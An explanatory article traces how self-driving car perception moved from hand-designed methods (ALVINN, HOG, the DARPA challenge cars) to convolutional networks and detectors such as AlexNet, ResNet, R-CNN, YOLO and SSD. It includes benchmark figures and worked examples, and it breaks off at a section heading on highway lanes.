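# Self-driving car perception and the image-recognition advances that enabled it

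## What a self-driving car must perceive, and how it was done before 2012

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. Perception is the part of that system that uses sensor data to work out what things are around the car, where they are and how they are moving. Researchers began building such systems in the 1980s, and for about 25 years they relied mostly on hand-designed methods. Around 2012, convolutional networks overtook these methods at recognising what an image shows. Convolutional networks are neural networks that slide small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. Self-driving car programmes adopted them within a few years.

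Suppose a car is driving down a two-lane city street at 50 km/h. Ahead, a police car with flashing lights is stopped half in the lane. A row of cones runs from its rear bumper to the lane marking, and a cyclist is about to reach them. The approaching car has to work out what each of these is, where it is, how it is moving and what it may do next. The police car takes up about as much room as a delivery van, but an officer may step out from behind it. The cones would do little damage if hit, but they mark part of the lane as closed. The cyclist is riding straight ahead but will very probably swing left around the cones, into the car's path.

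Engineers usually split this work into a chain of steps. Sensors take readings, and perception turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The car also needs to know where it is, which it usually works out by matching its sensor readings to a stored map. Sacha Arnoud led perception work at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. In the 2018 lecture *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*, Arnoud described the map as a way to save computing. Roads and junctions don't change, so the car can load them in advance and use its computing power on what does, such as the colour of a traffic light.

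*Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes Stanford University's 2007 robot car of the same name, in which a sensor reading took about 300 milliseconds to affect the steering or brakes. At its top speed of 30 mph, the car travelled four metres in that time. Errors also pass from one stage to the next. For example, a planner cannot steer around a cyclist that the perception system did not report.

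Predicting an object's next move also depends on recognizing what kind of object it is. A person on foot can leap sideways, for example, but Chris Urmson, who led the technical work on a rival car at Carnegie Mellon University, told Washington Technology in *Pedal to the metal* (2008) that vehicles can only go where their wheels point and "can't leap sideways".

### Cameras, radar and lidar

A camera gives a dense, detailed colour image, which is enough to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from the image, which Arnoud called difficult and computationally demanding. Cameras also depend on the light and on a clean lens.

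Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works equally well day and night and returns a cloud of points that traces the shape of whatever the pulses hit. The points give little indication of what the object is, and fog or heavy rain scatters the pulses. Radar works in much the same way but uses radio waves, which pass through bad weather far better, and it measures an object's speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Its outlines are coarse, so a pedestrian next to a parked car may not stand out.

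Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) listed the sensors on their car, Boss, in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*. The main roof lidar covered the full circle around the car in steps of a tenth of a degree, but only out to 70 metres. The long-range radar reached 200 metres but covered only a narrow cone. Because each sensor has limits like these, most self-driving cars combine readings from cameras, lidar and radar into one account of the scene, which is called sensor fusion.

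### Missed objects and false alarms

Driving requires detection, which means finding every object of certain kinds in a scene and marking where each one is. Classification gives one label to a whole image, or to a region already cut out of it, and doing this well does not guarantee good detection. When Dollár, Wojek and colleagues compared pedestrian detectors in *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), they found that scores on cut-out windows only weakly matched scores on whole images.

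A detector can miss a real object or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not there. The miss rate is the share of real objects it fails to find. Suppose 100 street images contain 50 pedestrians, and a detector draws 48 boxes, 38 on pedestrians and 10 on lampposts and shadows. It has missed 12 of the 50 pedestrians, a miss rate of 24%, and raised one false alarm per ten images. Each box has a confidence score, and an engineer can lower the score at which a box counts. If the same detector then finds 44 pedestrians, its miss rate falls to 12%, but its false alarms rise from 10 to 60. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because it can fall even when the detector has not improved.

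How much a missed detection matters depends on who is responsible for driving. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the scale of driving automation the industry uses, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive anywhere a person could). At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise, so an attentive human can still brake for a cyclist the system missed. At Level 4, driverless operation, no human is responsible for driving, so nobody makes up for the system's miss.

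A Level 4 car drives itself only under the conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and hours. When Waymo first ran cars without a safety driver, in November 2017, it kept them to what Arnoud called a fairly constrained area of Chandler, Arizona. Narrow conditions make perception easier because the engineers know in advance much of what the car will encounter.

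### A network that steered, and features made by hand

One of the earliest systems to drive a vehicle from camera images was a neural network, which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon described in *ALVINN* (1989). The network took in 1,217 numbers: a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, an 8-by-32 grid of laser distances, and one value for whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, plus one that passed on the road's relative brightness for use with the next image. The vehicle steered in the direction with the strongest output.

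Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. It then drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny autumn weather. His colleagues' conventional image-processing system drove the same course twice as fast, but on a faster computer. That system had taken many months of tuning to reach that accuracy, while the network took half an hour to train. Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that by 1990 a later version could learn to drive on a new kind of road in under five minutes by imitating a human driver.

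ALVINN went straight from image to steering, without producing a list of objects. In the 1989 tests, Pomerleau could replace the laser readings with a picture of an empty scene without visible loss, since the task was only to stay on the road. At a fork, the outputs could favour both branches, and the steering would swing between them. Pomerleau still planned to add stopping for obstacles.

Research on finding people in images took a different approach. Its most influential method was the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005. Nearly every later detector in Dollár and colleagues' comparison used some form of HOG.

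The detector looks at a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high. At every pixel it computes the gradient, meaning how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and tallies the gradient directions in each cell in nine bins, giving strong edges more weight. The side of a leg fills one bin and the top of a shoulder another. The detector then groups neighbouring cells two by two and rescales the tallies in each group, so that a person in shade gives roughly the same numbers as a person in sunlight. The window has 105 overlapping groups of 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers in all.

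A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the window as containing a person if the total passes a threshold. It learns the weights from training windows with and without people, but researchers design all the earlier steps (the cells, the bins and the rescaling) by hand. To find people anywhere in an image, the program repeats the sum at positions all over the image and on copies of it at many sizes, then merges overlapping detections.

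### The desert, the mock city and Google's ten routes

The teams that built whole cars in those years mostly avoided having to recognise objects. They tested their cars in a series of contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course, and the best of them travelled 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley came first in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

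Stanley found obstacles with five lasers on its roof. As Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley*, the software marked an obstacle wherever two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a critical amount. Applied directly, this rule failed because an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt could make a flat road appear to contain an obstacle. With a threshold of 15 centimetres, the software marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between the two laser readings. They accounted for this in the test, tuned the settings on ground that a human had driven over, and cut the figure to 0.002%.

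Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only to about 22 metres, which was far enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team reckoned that it needed 35 mph. Stanley's software therefore learned the colours of the road that the lasers had just cleared and looked for the same colours in the camera image, up to 70 metres ahead. The researchers did not trust the result enough to steer by it, but they used it to control speed. If the image showed no clear corridor within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to a speed at which the lasers sufficed.

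The desert races had no moving obstacles, as Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) noted in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*. The Urban Challenge of November 2007, on a former air base in California, added traffic, and DARPA called it the first time autonomous vehicles had interacted with both manned and unmanned traffic in an urban setting. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Boss won and Junior came second. Urmson and colleagues relied on lidar and radar because they thought direct measurements of range and speed would be more useful in the contest than camera data, which was richer but harder to interpret.

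Junior shows how far a car could get this way. Its main lidar swept 64 beams around the car, which drew rings on flat ground. Where neighbouring rings were closer together than they would be on flat ground, something was rising from the road. This method could detect kerbs, and Montemerlo and colleagues knew of no collision with an obstacle during the event. To find moving objects, the software compared successive scans and looked for space that had become occupied or empty. It tracked each moving object as a rectangle with a position, heading, speed and size, so it would not have distinguished a police car from a van of the same dimensions. The organisers supplied much of the information about what things were in a digital street map that included lanes and stop signs, so Junior could stop at a sign without having to recognise it.

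Google began its self-driving project in 2009 with people from the DARPA teams. One was Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Junior and later became Waymo's chief technology officer. In Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap*, Dolgov recalled that the first two goals were to drive 100,000 miles autonomously and to complete ten 100-mile routes from start to finish. The team met both in a little under two years. The routes included narrow roads in the Santa Cruz Mountains, busy freeways, the Lake Tahoe area and the centre of San Francisco. Arnoud dated their completion to 2010, before deep learning was in industrial use. The cars carried a spinning lidar on the roof and followed detailed maps that Google had made beforehand by driving the same roads with a human driver.

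That was an achievement, but a thousand chosen miles are almost no guide to how often the car would fail on other days. Arnoud summed up the following years by saying that "when you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go".

### What cameras could find in 2011

The best public measure of what a camera alone could do was the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. To build it, Dollár and colleagues filmed about ten hours of video from a car in ordinary Los Angeles traffic and drew 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 different people. Detectors are scored on every 30th frame of the test portion, a total of 4,024 images according to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016).

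"Pedestrian Detection: An Evaluation of the State of the Art" tested sixteen detectors and sorted the results by how tall each person appeared in the image. At 55 km/h, a person 80 pixels tall is a second and a half away, and a person 30 pixels tall is four seconds away. A car must detect people between those two sizes to brake or warn its driver in time, and most of the people in the video were in this range. With one false alarm allowed per ten images, even the best detectors missed around 80% of people in this range. They also missed 20 to 30% of nearer people, and nearly everyone who was more than about a third hidden. This false-alarm limit was lenient, since it allows three false alarms every second in video at 30 frames a second.

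Each detector's summary score was its average miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates, from one per hundred images to one per image, counting only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view. On this measure, HOG missed 68% of people, and the best detector, which added motion cues to HOG, missed 51%. The best detector took about 50 seconds per image even when it searched only for people over 100 pixels tall.

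These figures somewhat understate how well the cameras of the day worked in use. Most of the detectors had been trained on a collection of mostly holiday photographs. On that collection's own test pictures, which were sharper and showed people larger, the best detector missed only about 20% of them. A working car could also track people from frame to frame and check the camera against other sensors. Image quality was not the main obstacle, since human annotators could reliably pick out people in the camera images down to about 30 pixels. Dollár and colleagues thought the gap between detectors and people was unlikely to close without "major leaps in our understanding". Such a leap came the following year from research on classifying ordinary photographs, with a convolutional network called AlexNet.

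## How convolutional networks took over image recognition, 2012 to 2015

Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, which is named after him, at the University of Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in classifying photographs, and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, the year Pomerleau described ALVINN, but AlexNet was far larger and learned from far more pictures.

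### How a convolutional network works

AlexNet's first layer takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. Each filter is a block of 363 weights, 11 pixels wide, 11 high and 3 colours deep. The program lays the filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A large total means this patch of the photograph matches the filter's pattern. The program then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole photograph. The totals form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

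AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters and about 35,000 weights. ALVINN's first layer had about as many for a far smaller picture, because each of its hidden units had a separate weight for every input. If AlexNet's first layer were connected that way, its 150,528 inputs and 253,440 outputs, as counted by Krizhevsky and colleagues, would require about 38 billion weights. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth finding in one part of a picture is worth finding in every other part.

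After some of its layers, AlexNet shrinks the feature maps by pooling. It keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 block, moving two steps at a time, so the new map is about half as wide. The smaller map still shows that a pattern occurred, but its location is less precise.

The filters in the next layer slide over these feature maps instead of pixels, so they can pick out combinations of the earlier patterns, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Each further layer combines the patterns found by the layer before it. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which scores each of 1,000 categories. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

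The weights start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them by a procedure called gradient descent. The program runs 128 labelled photographs through the network and measures how far its probabilities were from the correct labels. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would make that error larger or smaller, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. AlexNet went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, or some 840,000 rounds of adjustment. By the end, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour. AlexNet had learned from labelled photographs something similar to the edge directions that Dalal and Triggs chose by hand for HOG, and it learned all its later layers in the same way.

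A network with 60 million weights can memorise 1.2 million photographs. To prevent this, the Toronto team trained theirs on random crops and mirror images of each photograph. They also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers at each training step so that no unit could rely on particular others.

### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that ImageNet's creators based on part of the collection. Entrants got about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, 120 of which were dog breeds. The organisers scored each entry on 100,000 test photographs whose labels they kept secret.

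Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things. If the label was "strawberry" and the picture also contained an apple, a program with one guess could correctly name the apple and be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an error, called a top-5 error, only if all five were wrong.

The 2012 entry averaged seven versions of AlexNet and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Two of the seven had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging the other five gave an error of 16.4%, and a single AlexNet had 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, all built on hand-designed features, so AlexNet's advantage did not depend on averaging or extra data. By 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks. The table gives the leading results for entries trained only on the photographs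 the contest supplied.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | Convolutional, 8 layers | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | VGG (second) | Convolutional, up to 19 layers | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | Convolutional, 22 layers | 6.7% |
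| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | Convolutional, up to 152 layers | 3.57% |

### Why the networks grew deeper

The 2014 networks were deeper than AlexNet but limited the number of weights. At Oxford, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced large filters with stacks of 3-by-3 ones in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). A stack of three such layers covers a 7-by-7 patch of its input, the same area as a single layer of 7-by-7 filters. If each layer reads and produces C feature maps, the stack needs 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights, while the single layer needs 49C². The stack also sets negative totals to zero three times instead of once, so it can represent more complicated patterns. Their network, VGG, improved steadily as they increased its depth from 11 layers to 19, then stopped improving.

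Google's GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side in each block and used 1-by-1 filters to reduce computation. A 1-by-1 filter covers a single position and mixes the values of all the feature maps there, so a few of them can condense many maps into a few. For example, a layer of 5-by-5 filters that turns 256 maps into 64 needs about 410,000 weights. If 1-by-1 filters first condense the 256 maps to 32, the total falls to about 59,000. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* that this design let them make the network deeper and wider while keeping computation constant. GoogLeNet had 7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, according to the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018).

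Adding still more layers made networks less accurate. At Microsoft Research, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two ordinary networks, one with 18 layers and one with 34, for *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The deeper network's top guess was wrong on 28.5% of new photographs, against 27.9% for the shallower one. It also did worse on the training photographs, so memorising them was not the cause. In principle, the 34-layer network could have matched the other by copying its 18 layers and having the remaining 16 pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find even that solution.

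Kaiming He and colleagues added a shortcut around every pair of layers, which carries the pair's input, x, forward and adds it to what the pair computes, F(x). Because the output is F(x) + x, the layers have to learn only the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output. If a pair should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push the pair's weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers to reproduce their input exactly. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%.

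The team could then train a 152-layer network that still needed fewer calculations per image than VGG. It remained unclear why ordinary deep networks trained so badly. The usual explanation was that the correction signal fades as it passes back through many layers, but He and colleagues checked and found that it had not faded. Adding more layers did not always help. On a small collection of tiny images, a residual network of 1,202 layers fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new images than one of 110 layers.

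### Data, graphics processors and design

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012, but until shortly before then, labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of images, too few for a network of AlexNet's size. The hardware was also too slow. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that training AlexNet took roughly 650 million billion arithmetic operations. Sliding a filter across an image means doing the same small sum at thousands of positions, and graphics processors can do those sums at the same time. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors, each about eight times as fast as an ordinary processor of the day. Training took five to six days, and would have taken well over a month on an ordinary processor.

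After 2012, design mattered more, at least on this task. The contest's training photographs did not change between 2012 and 2015, so the fall in error from 16.4% to 3.57% did not come from new data. Adding data without changing much else had a modest effect. When the Toronto team first trained a slightly deeper AlexNet on all 15 million images of the full collection, its error was 16.6%, against 18.2% for the standard version. Computing power is harder to separate out, because the later networks also took longer to train. VGG, for example, needed two to three weeks on four newer graphics processors. The clearest evidence for design comes from two 34-layer networks at Microsoft. They had the same number of weights and needed almost the same amount of computation, but the one with shortcuts had an error 3.5 points lower.

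### The claim of human-level vision

Russakovsky and colleagues also tested people on the same task. They built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 6.8%. Another annotator, who practised on only 100 photographs, had an error of 12.0%.

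In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), below the human figure of 5.1%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits their later network, ResNet, with beating the human figure first. On a sample of 1,500 photographs, the gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is two or three pictures, which is too few to show a real difference. ResNet's 3.57% was more clearly below the human figure, but that figure came from one annotator. On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, and GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

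The first annotator and GoogLeNet differed more in the kinds of mistake they made than in their totals. More than a third of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar species and breeds, mostly of animals, and another quarter from not realising that a category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a stem, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. GoogLeNet also had far more trouble than the annotator with filtered images and drawings. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general.

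Small objects matter most for driving. The labelled object filled 36% of an ImageNet photograph on average, while a pedestrian 80 pixels tall in the Caltech video, already close to the car, filled about 1% of the image. A car must also locate the pedestrian, which the classification score did not measure. In the 2014 contest task that required both naming an object and drawing a box around one example of it, the lowest error was 25.3%, almost four times the lowest classification error. The boxes marked only positions in the image. ImageNet's labels contained no distances, and a single photograph cannot show how fast anything is moving.

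The contest also set no time limit. The Toronto team ran each network on ten crops of every photograph and averaged the predictions, and GoogLeNet's team used 144 crops, according to Simonyan and Zisserman. A self-driving car has to process images as fast as its cameras produce them. The 19-layer VGG needed 19.6 billion multiply-adds for one crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which would cover only a small part of one camera's view. Processing that crop 30 times a second would take about three quarters of the peak speed of one of AlexNet's graphics processors.

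The contest hardly tested recognition of rare objects. Every category had between 732 and 1,300 training photographs and 100 test photographs, whereas on a road ordinary cars are everywhere and an overturned lorry may appear once in years of driving. The network also had to divide its probabilities among the listed categories, so it could not answer "none of these", and the list had no general category for a person. All mistakes counted equally. Until 2011 the organisers also calculated a score that treated mistaking a dog for a container ship as worse than confusing two dog breeds, but they dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the main score.

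### What later research found in the test photographs

The classification contest ended in 2017 with a winning error of 2.25%. Researchers still report ImageNet scores, mostly on 50,000 publicly labelled photographs that the organisers drew from the same pool as the secret test set. They now usually count only a program's single best guess. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test photographs and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%.

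Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 public photographs and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs have more than one correct label. The two checks differed in method, which probably explains part of the gap. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who rewrote category definitions as they worked and looked up similar species in a wildlife database. Harder test sets that researchers have since built around ImageNet's categories also contain wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share in one of them, ImageNet-Hard, at 36% to 44%.

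The corrections barely changed the score of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels. It was right on 91.3% of the photographs by the old labels and 91.4% by the new ones, excluding those that show nothing from the list. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, because many acceptable answers had counted as errors under the old labels. When the team cut out every labelled object and showed it without most of its surroundings, EVA-02 named only 58% of the objects correctly.

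## Finding cars and people within an image, 2013 to 2016

An engineer can use a classifier such as AlexNet to find the pedestrians in a street image by running it on windows of many sizes all over the image, as Dalal and Triggs did with HOG. This is slow because there are about 100,000 windows per image, according to *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection With Deep Network Cascades* (Angelova, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2015). The speeds reported in the paper imply that a slimmed-down AlexNet needs about 40 seconds to process them all, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than half a kilometre.

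Running the network separately on every window of an image wastes nearly all of the computation. Most windows show only road, sky or wall, and because neighbouring windows overlap, the network computes the same features repeatedly. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers removed most of this waste.

### Scoring a detector

To decide whether a detector's box is correct, researchers usually divide the area it shares with the hand-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union, or overlap. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Most test sets of the time required at least 0.5, so this box counts as correct. If it were also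 20 pixels too low, the overlap would drop to 0.43, and the error would count as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

Average precision combines misses and false alarms in one number. Suppose the test pictures contain four pedestrians, and a detector reports five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Going down the list, the share of boxes so far that are right is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, who counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69%. Test sets differ in exactly how they take the average, and those with several categories also average over the categories. An average precision of 69% does not mean a miss rate of 31%, because it covers every confidence threshold, and an engineer still has to pick one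 for the car.

The standard test set for detection was PASCAL VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs with boxes around objects of 20 kinds, including people, cars, bicycles, dogs and sofas.

### R-CNN and its faster successors

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley (2013) cut the number of windows to about 2,000. They used an existing program, selective search, to group similar neighbouring pixels into regions that might be objects. Their detector, R-CNN, stretched or squashed each region into a 227-by-227-pixel square, the input size for its copy of AlexNet, and ran the network on it. A linear support vector machine for each category then scored the network's output. Where several boxes overlapped heavily, R-CNN kept the one with the highest score. The team had considered sliding AlexNet over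 the image, but each unit in its upper layers responds to a patch 195 pixels across, and these patches are spaced 32 pixels apart, which makes it hard to place a box accurately.

VOC had too few labelled pictures to train a large network from scratch, so the team started from weights trained on ImageNet. On the 2010 VOC test set, R-CNN had an average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for the deformable part model, a popular detector built on HOG. A detector that used the same 2,000 regions as R-CNN but hand-designed features had 35.1%. R-CNN had 50.2% without its last step, which corrects the position of each box, so learned features probably account for most of the gain. The gain over the deformable part model was much smaller for the objects a self-driving car most needs to detect. Average precision rose from 18% to 70% for dogs, but only from 48% to 58% for people and from 50% to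 60% for cars.

R-CNN took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor. Replacing AlexNet with the deeper VGG network made it more accurate but increased the time to 47 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres.

Fast R-CNN, which Ross Girshick published in 2015, runs the convolutional layers once on the whole image. For each region, it takes the matching patch of the feature maps, divides it into a fixed grid and keeps the largest value in each cell. Every region therefore yields the same number of values for the final layers, whatever its shape, and overlapping regions reuse the same features. This cut the network's time to 0.32 seconds per image. Selective search, which proposes the regions, still took about 1.5 seconds, so the total was 1.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres.

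*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced selective search with a small network that uses the same feature maps as Fast R-CNN. At each position on the maps, the network evaluates nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes. For each box it outputs a score for how likely the box is to contain an object, and four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 reference boxes. After removing near-duplicates, the program passes the 300 best to the Fast R-CNN layers. Proposing regions now took 10 milliseconds and the whole process took 198, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 2.8 metres. Accuracy rose slightly because the network learned to propose regions instead of following fixed rules. The speed comparison somewhat favours the new method, because selective search ran on an ordinary processor. Ren and colleagues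 acknowledged that a version for graphics processors would have been faster.

### Detectors that make a single pass

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) dropped the separate proposal step. Its detector, YOLO, resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains an object's centre detects that object. In one pass, the network outputs two boxes for each cell, a confidence score for each box and one set of category probabilities for the cell. That makes 98 boxes per image, compared with 300 regions for Faster R-CNN and about 2,000 for R-CNN. YOLO processed 45 images a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would move 0.3 metres between images.

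The coarse grid made YOLO less accurate. In a video frame of 640 by 480 pixels, each cell covers about 91 by 69 pixels. Several distant pedestrians can fit in that space, but YOLO can report at most two objects there, both of the same kind. Redmon and colleagues noted that it handled flocks of birds badly, and people waiting at a crossing pose the same problem. YOLO also placed its boxes less accurately than Fast R-CNN, and these placement errors outnumbered all its other errors combined. Besides being faster, YOLO raised fewer false alarms on empty background, which matters because a false alarm can make a car brake for nothing. Of Fast R-CNN's most confident detections, 13.6% contained no object, almost three times YOLO's share. Redmon and colleagues attributed the difference to YOLO processing the whole image at once, while Fast R-CNN judges each region with little of its surroundings.

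Dragomir Anguelov of the self-driving car company Zoox helped design SSD, the next single-pass detector. Instead of one coarse grid, SSD uses six feature maps of different resolutions, with fine ones for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. At each position it scores four or six preset boxes of different shapes, 8,732 in all. Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) found in *SSD* that predicting from a single feature map lowered average precision by about 12 points. SSD ran at 46 images a second when processing one at a time and 59 in batches of eight. The first figure is the relevant one for a car, which cannot wait for eight images to arrive.

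The table compares the five detectors on the 2012 version of the VOC test set. All except YOLO used VGG.

| Detector | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h | Average precision, all 20 categories | Average precision, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 47 s | 650 m | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| Fast R-CNN | 1.8 s | 25 m | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| YOLO | 0.022 s | 0.3 m | 57.9% | 63.5% |
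| SSD | 0.022 s | 0.3 m | 72.4% | 79.4% |

R-CNN was trained on fewer pictures than the others, which partly explains its lower score. Redmon and Liu timed their detectors on a newer graphics card, on which Faster R-CNN took about a seventh of a second. On that card, SSD was still about six times as fast as Faster R-CNN and roughly as accurate.

SSD was much more accurate on large objects than on small ones. On COCO, a harder collection with smaller objects and stricter scoring, the version that shrinks every picture to 300 by 300 pixels had an average precision of 39.6% on large objects and 5.3% on small ones. At that size, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall in a 480-pixel-high video frame is about 31 pixels tall. A version that took in 512 by 512 pixels reached 9.0% on small objects but processed only 19 images a second.

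### Google's pedestrian detector

Angelova and colleagues worked at Google Research and Google X, which then housed the self-driving car project. One of them was Alex Krizhevsky, who had built AlexNet. They kept the old method of classifying windows of the image but sped it up with a cascade, a series of classifiers in which each stage rejects some windows so the slower stages after it have fewer to examine.

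The Google team's pedestrian detector had three stages. The first was an existing detector that used hand-designed features. It originally had 2,000 steps and ran at 100 images a second, but it rejected too many real pedestrians. The team kept only the first 200 steps, which took 7 milliseconds to discard the windows that were easiest to rule out and left about 1,400 per image. A tiny convolutional network with three hidden layers then took another 7 milliseconds, and a slimmed-down AlexNet classified the remaining windows in 53 milliseconds. Processing an image of 640 by 480 pixels took 67 milliseconds in total, or 15 images a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves a little under a metre in those 67 milliseconds.

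The Google team tested its detector on the Caltech street videos. Trained on Caltech's own training videos, the detector had an average miss rate of 31.1%, compared with 68% for HOG and 51% for the best detector of 2011 on the same measure. Adding two other public collections of pedestrian images to the training data lowered the rate to 26.2%.

The most accurate pedestrian detectors still used hand-designed features rather than deep networks. The best ones the team listed also used motion between frames and had a 22% miss rate on the Caltech benchmark. A hand-designed detector that didn't use motion missed 29% but took about eight seconds per image. Among detectors fast enough for a car, the Google one was well ahead. A rival that ran at 16 images a second missed 42%, and the 100-image-a-second detector used as the Google detector's first stage missed 50%.

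The team also trained the cascade only on its own collection, which was about as large as Caltech's but had sharper images. Its miss rate on the Caltech test was 30.2%, slightly lower than that of the version trained on Caltech images. Earlier detectors trained on other collections had miss rates of at least 50%. This is good evidence that the networks were learning what people look like in general, not just the look of one camera's pictures. It also suggests that more and better images were an easy way to improve them. Training without ImageNet weights raised the miss rate by about three points.

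A detector that misses a quarter of the people in clear view is far from good enough for a driverless car, even if tracking over several frames and using other sensors would catch many of those it misses. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* found that the best detectors of 2015 still made about ten times as many errors as human annotators. Google's car programme later reported a hundredfold cut in pedestrian-detection errors from its own tests, a much larger gain than the public results show.

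### Cars and lanes on the highway

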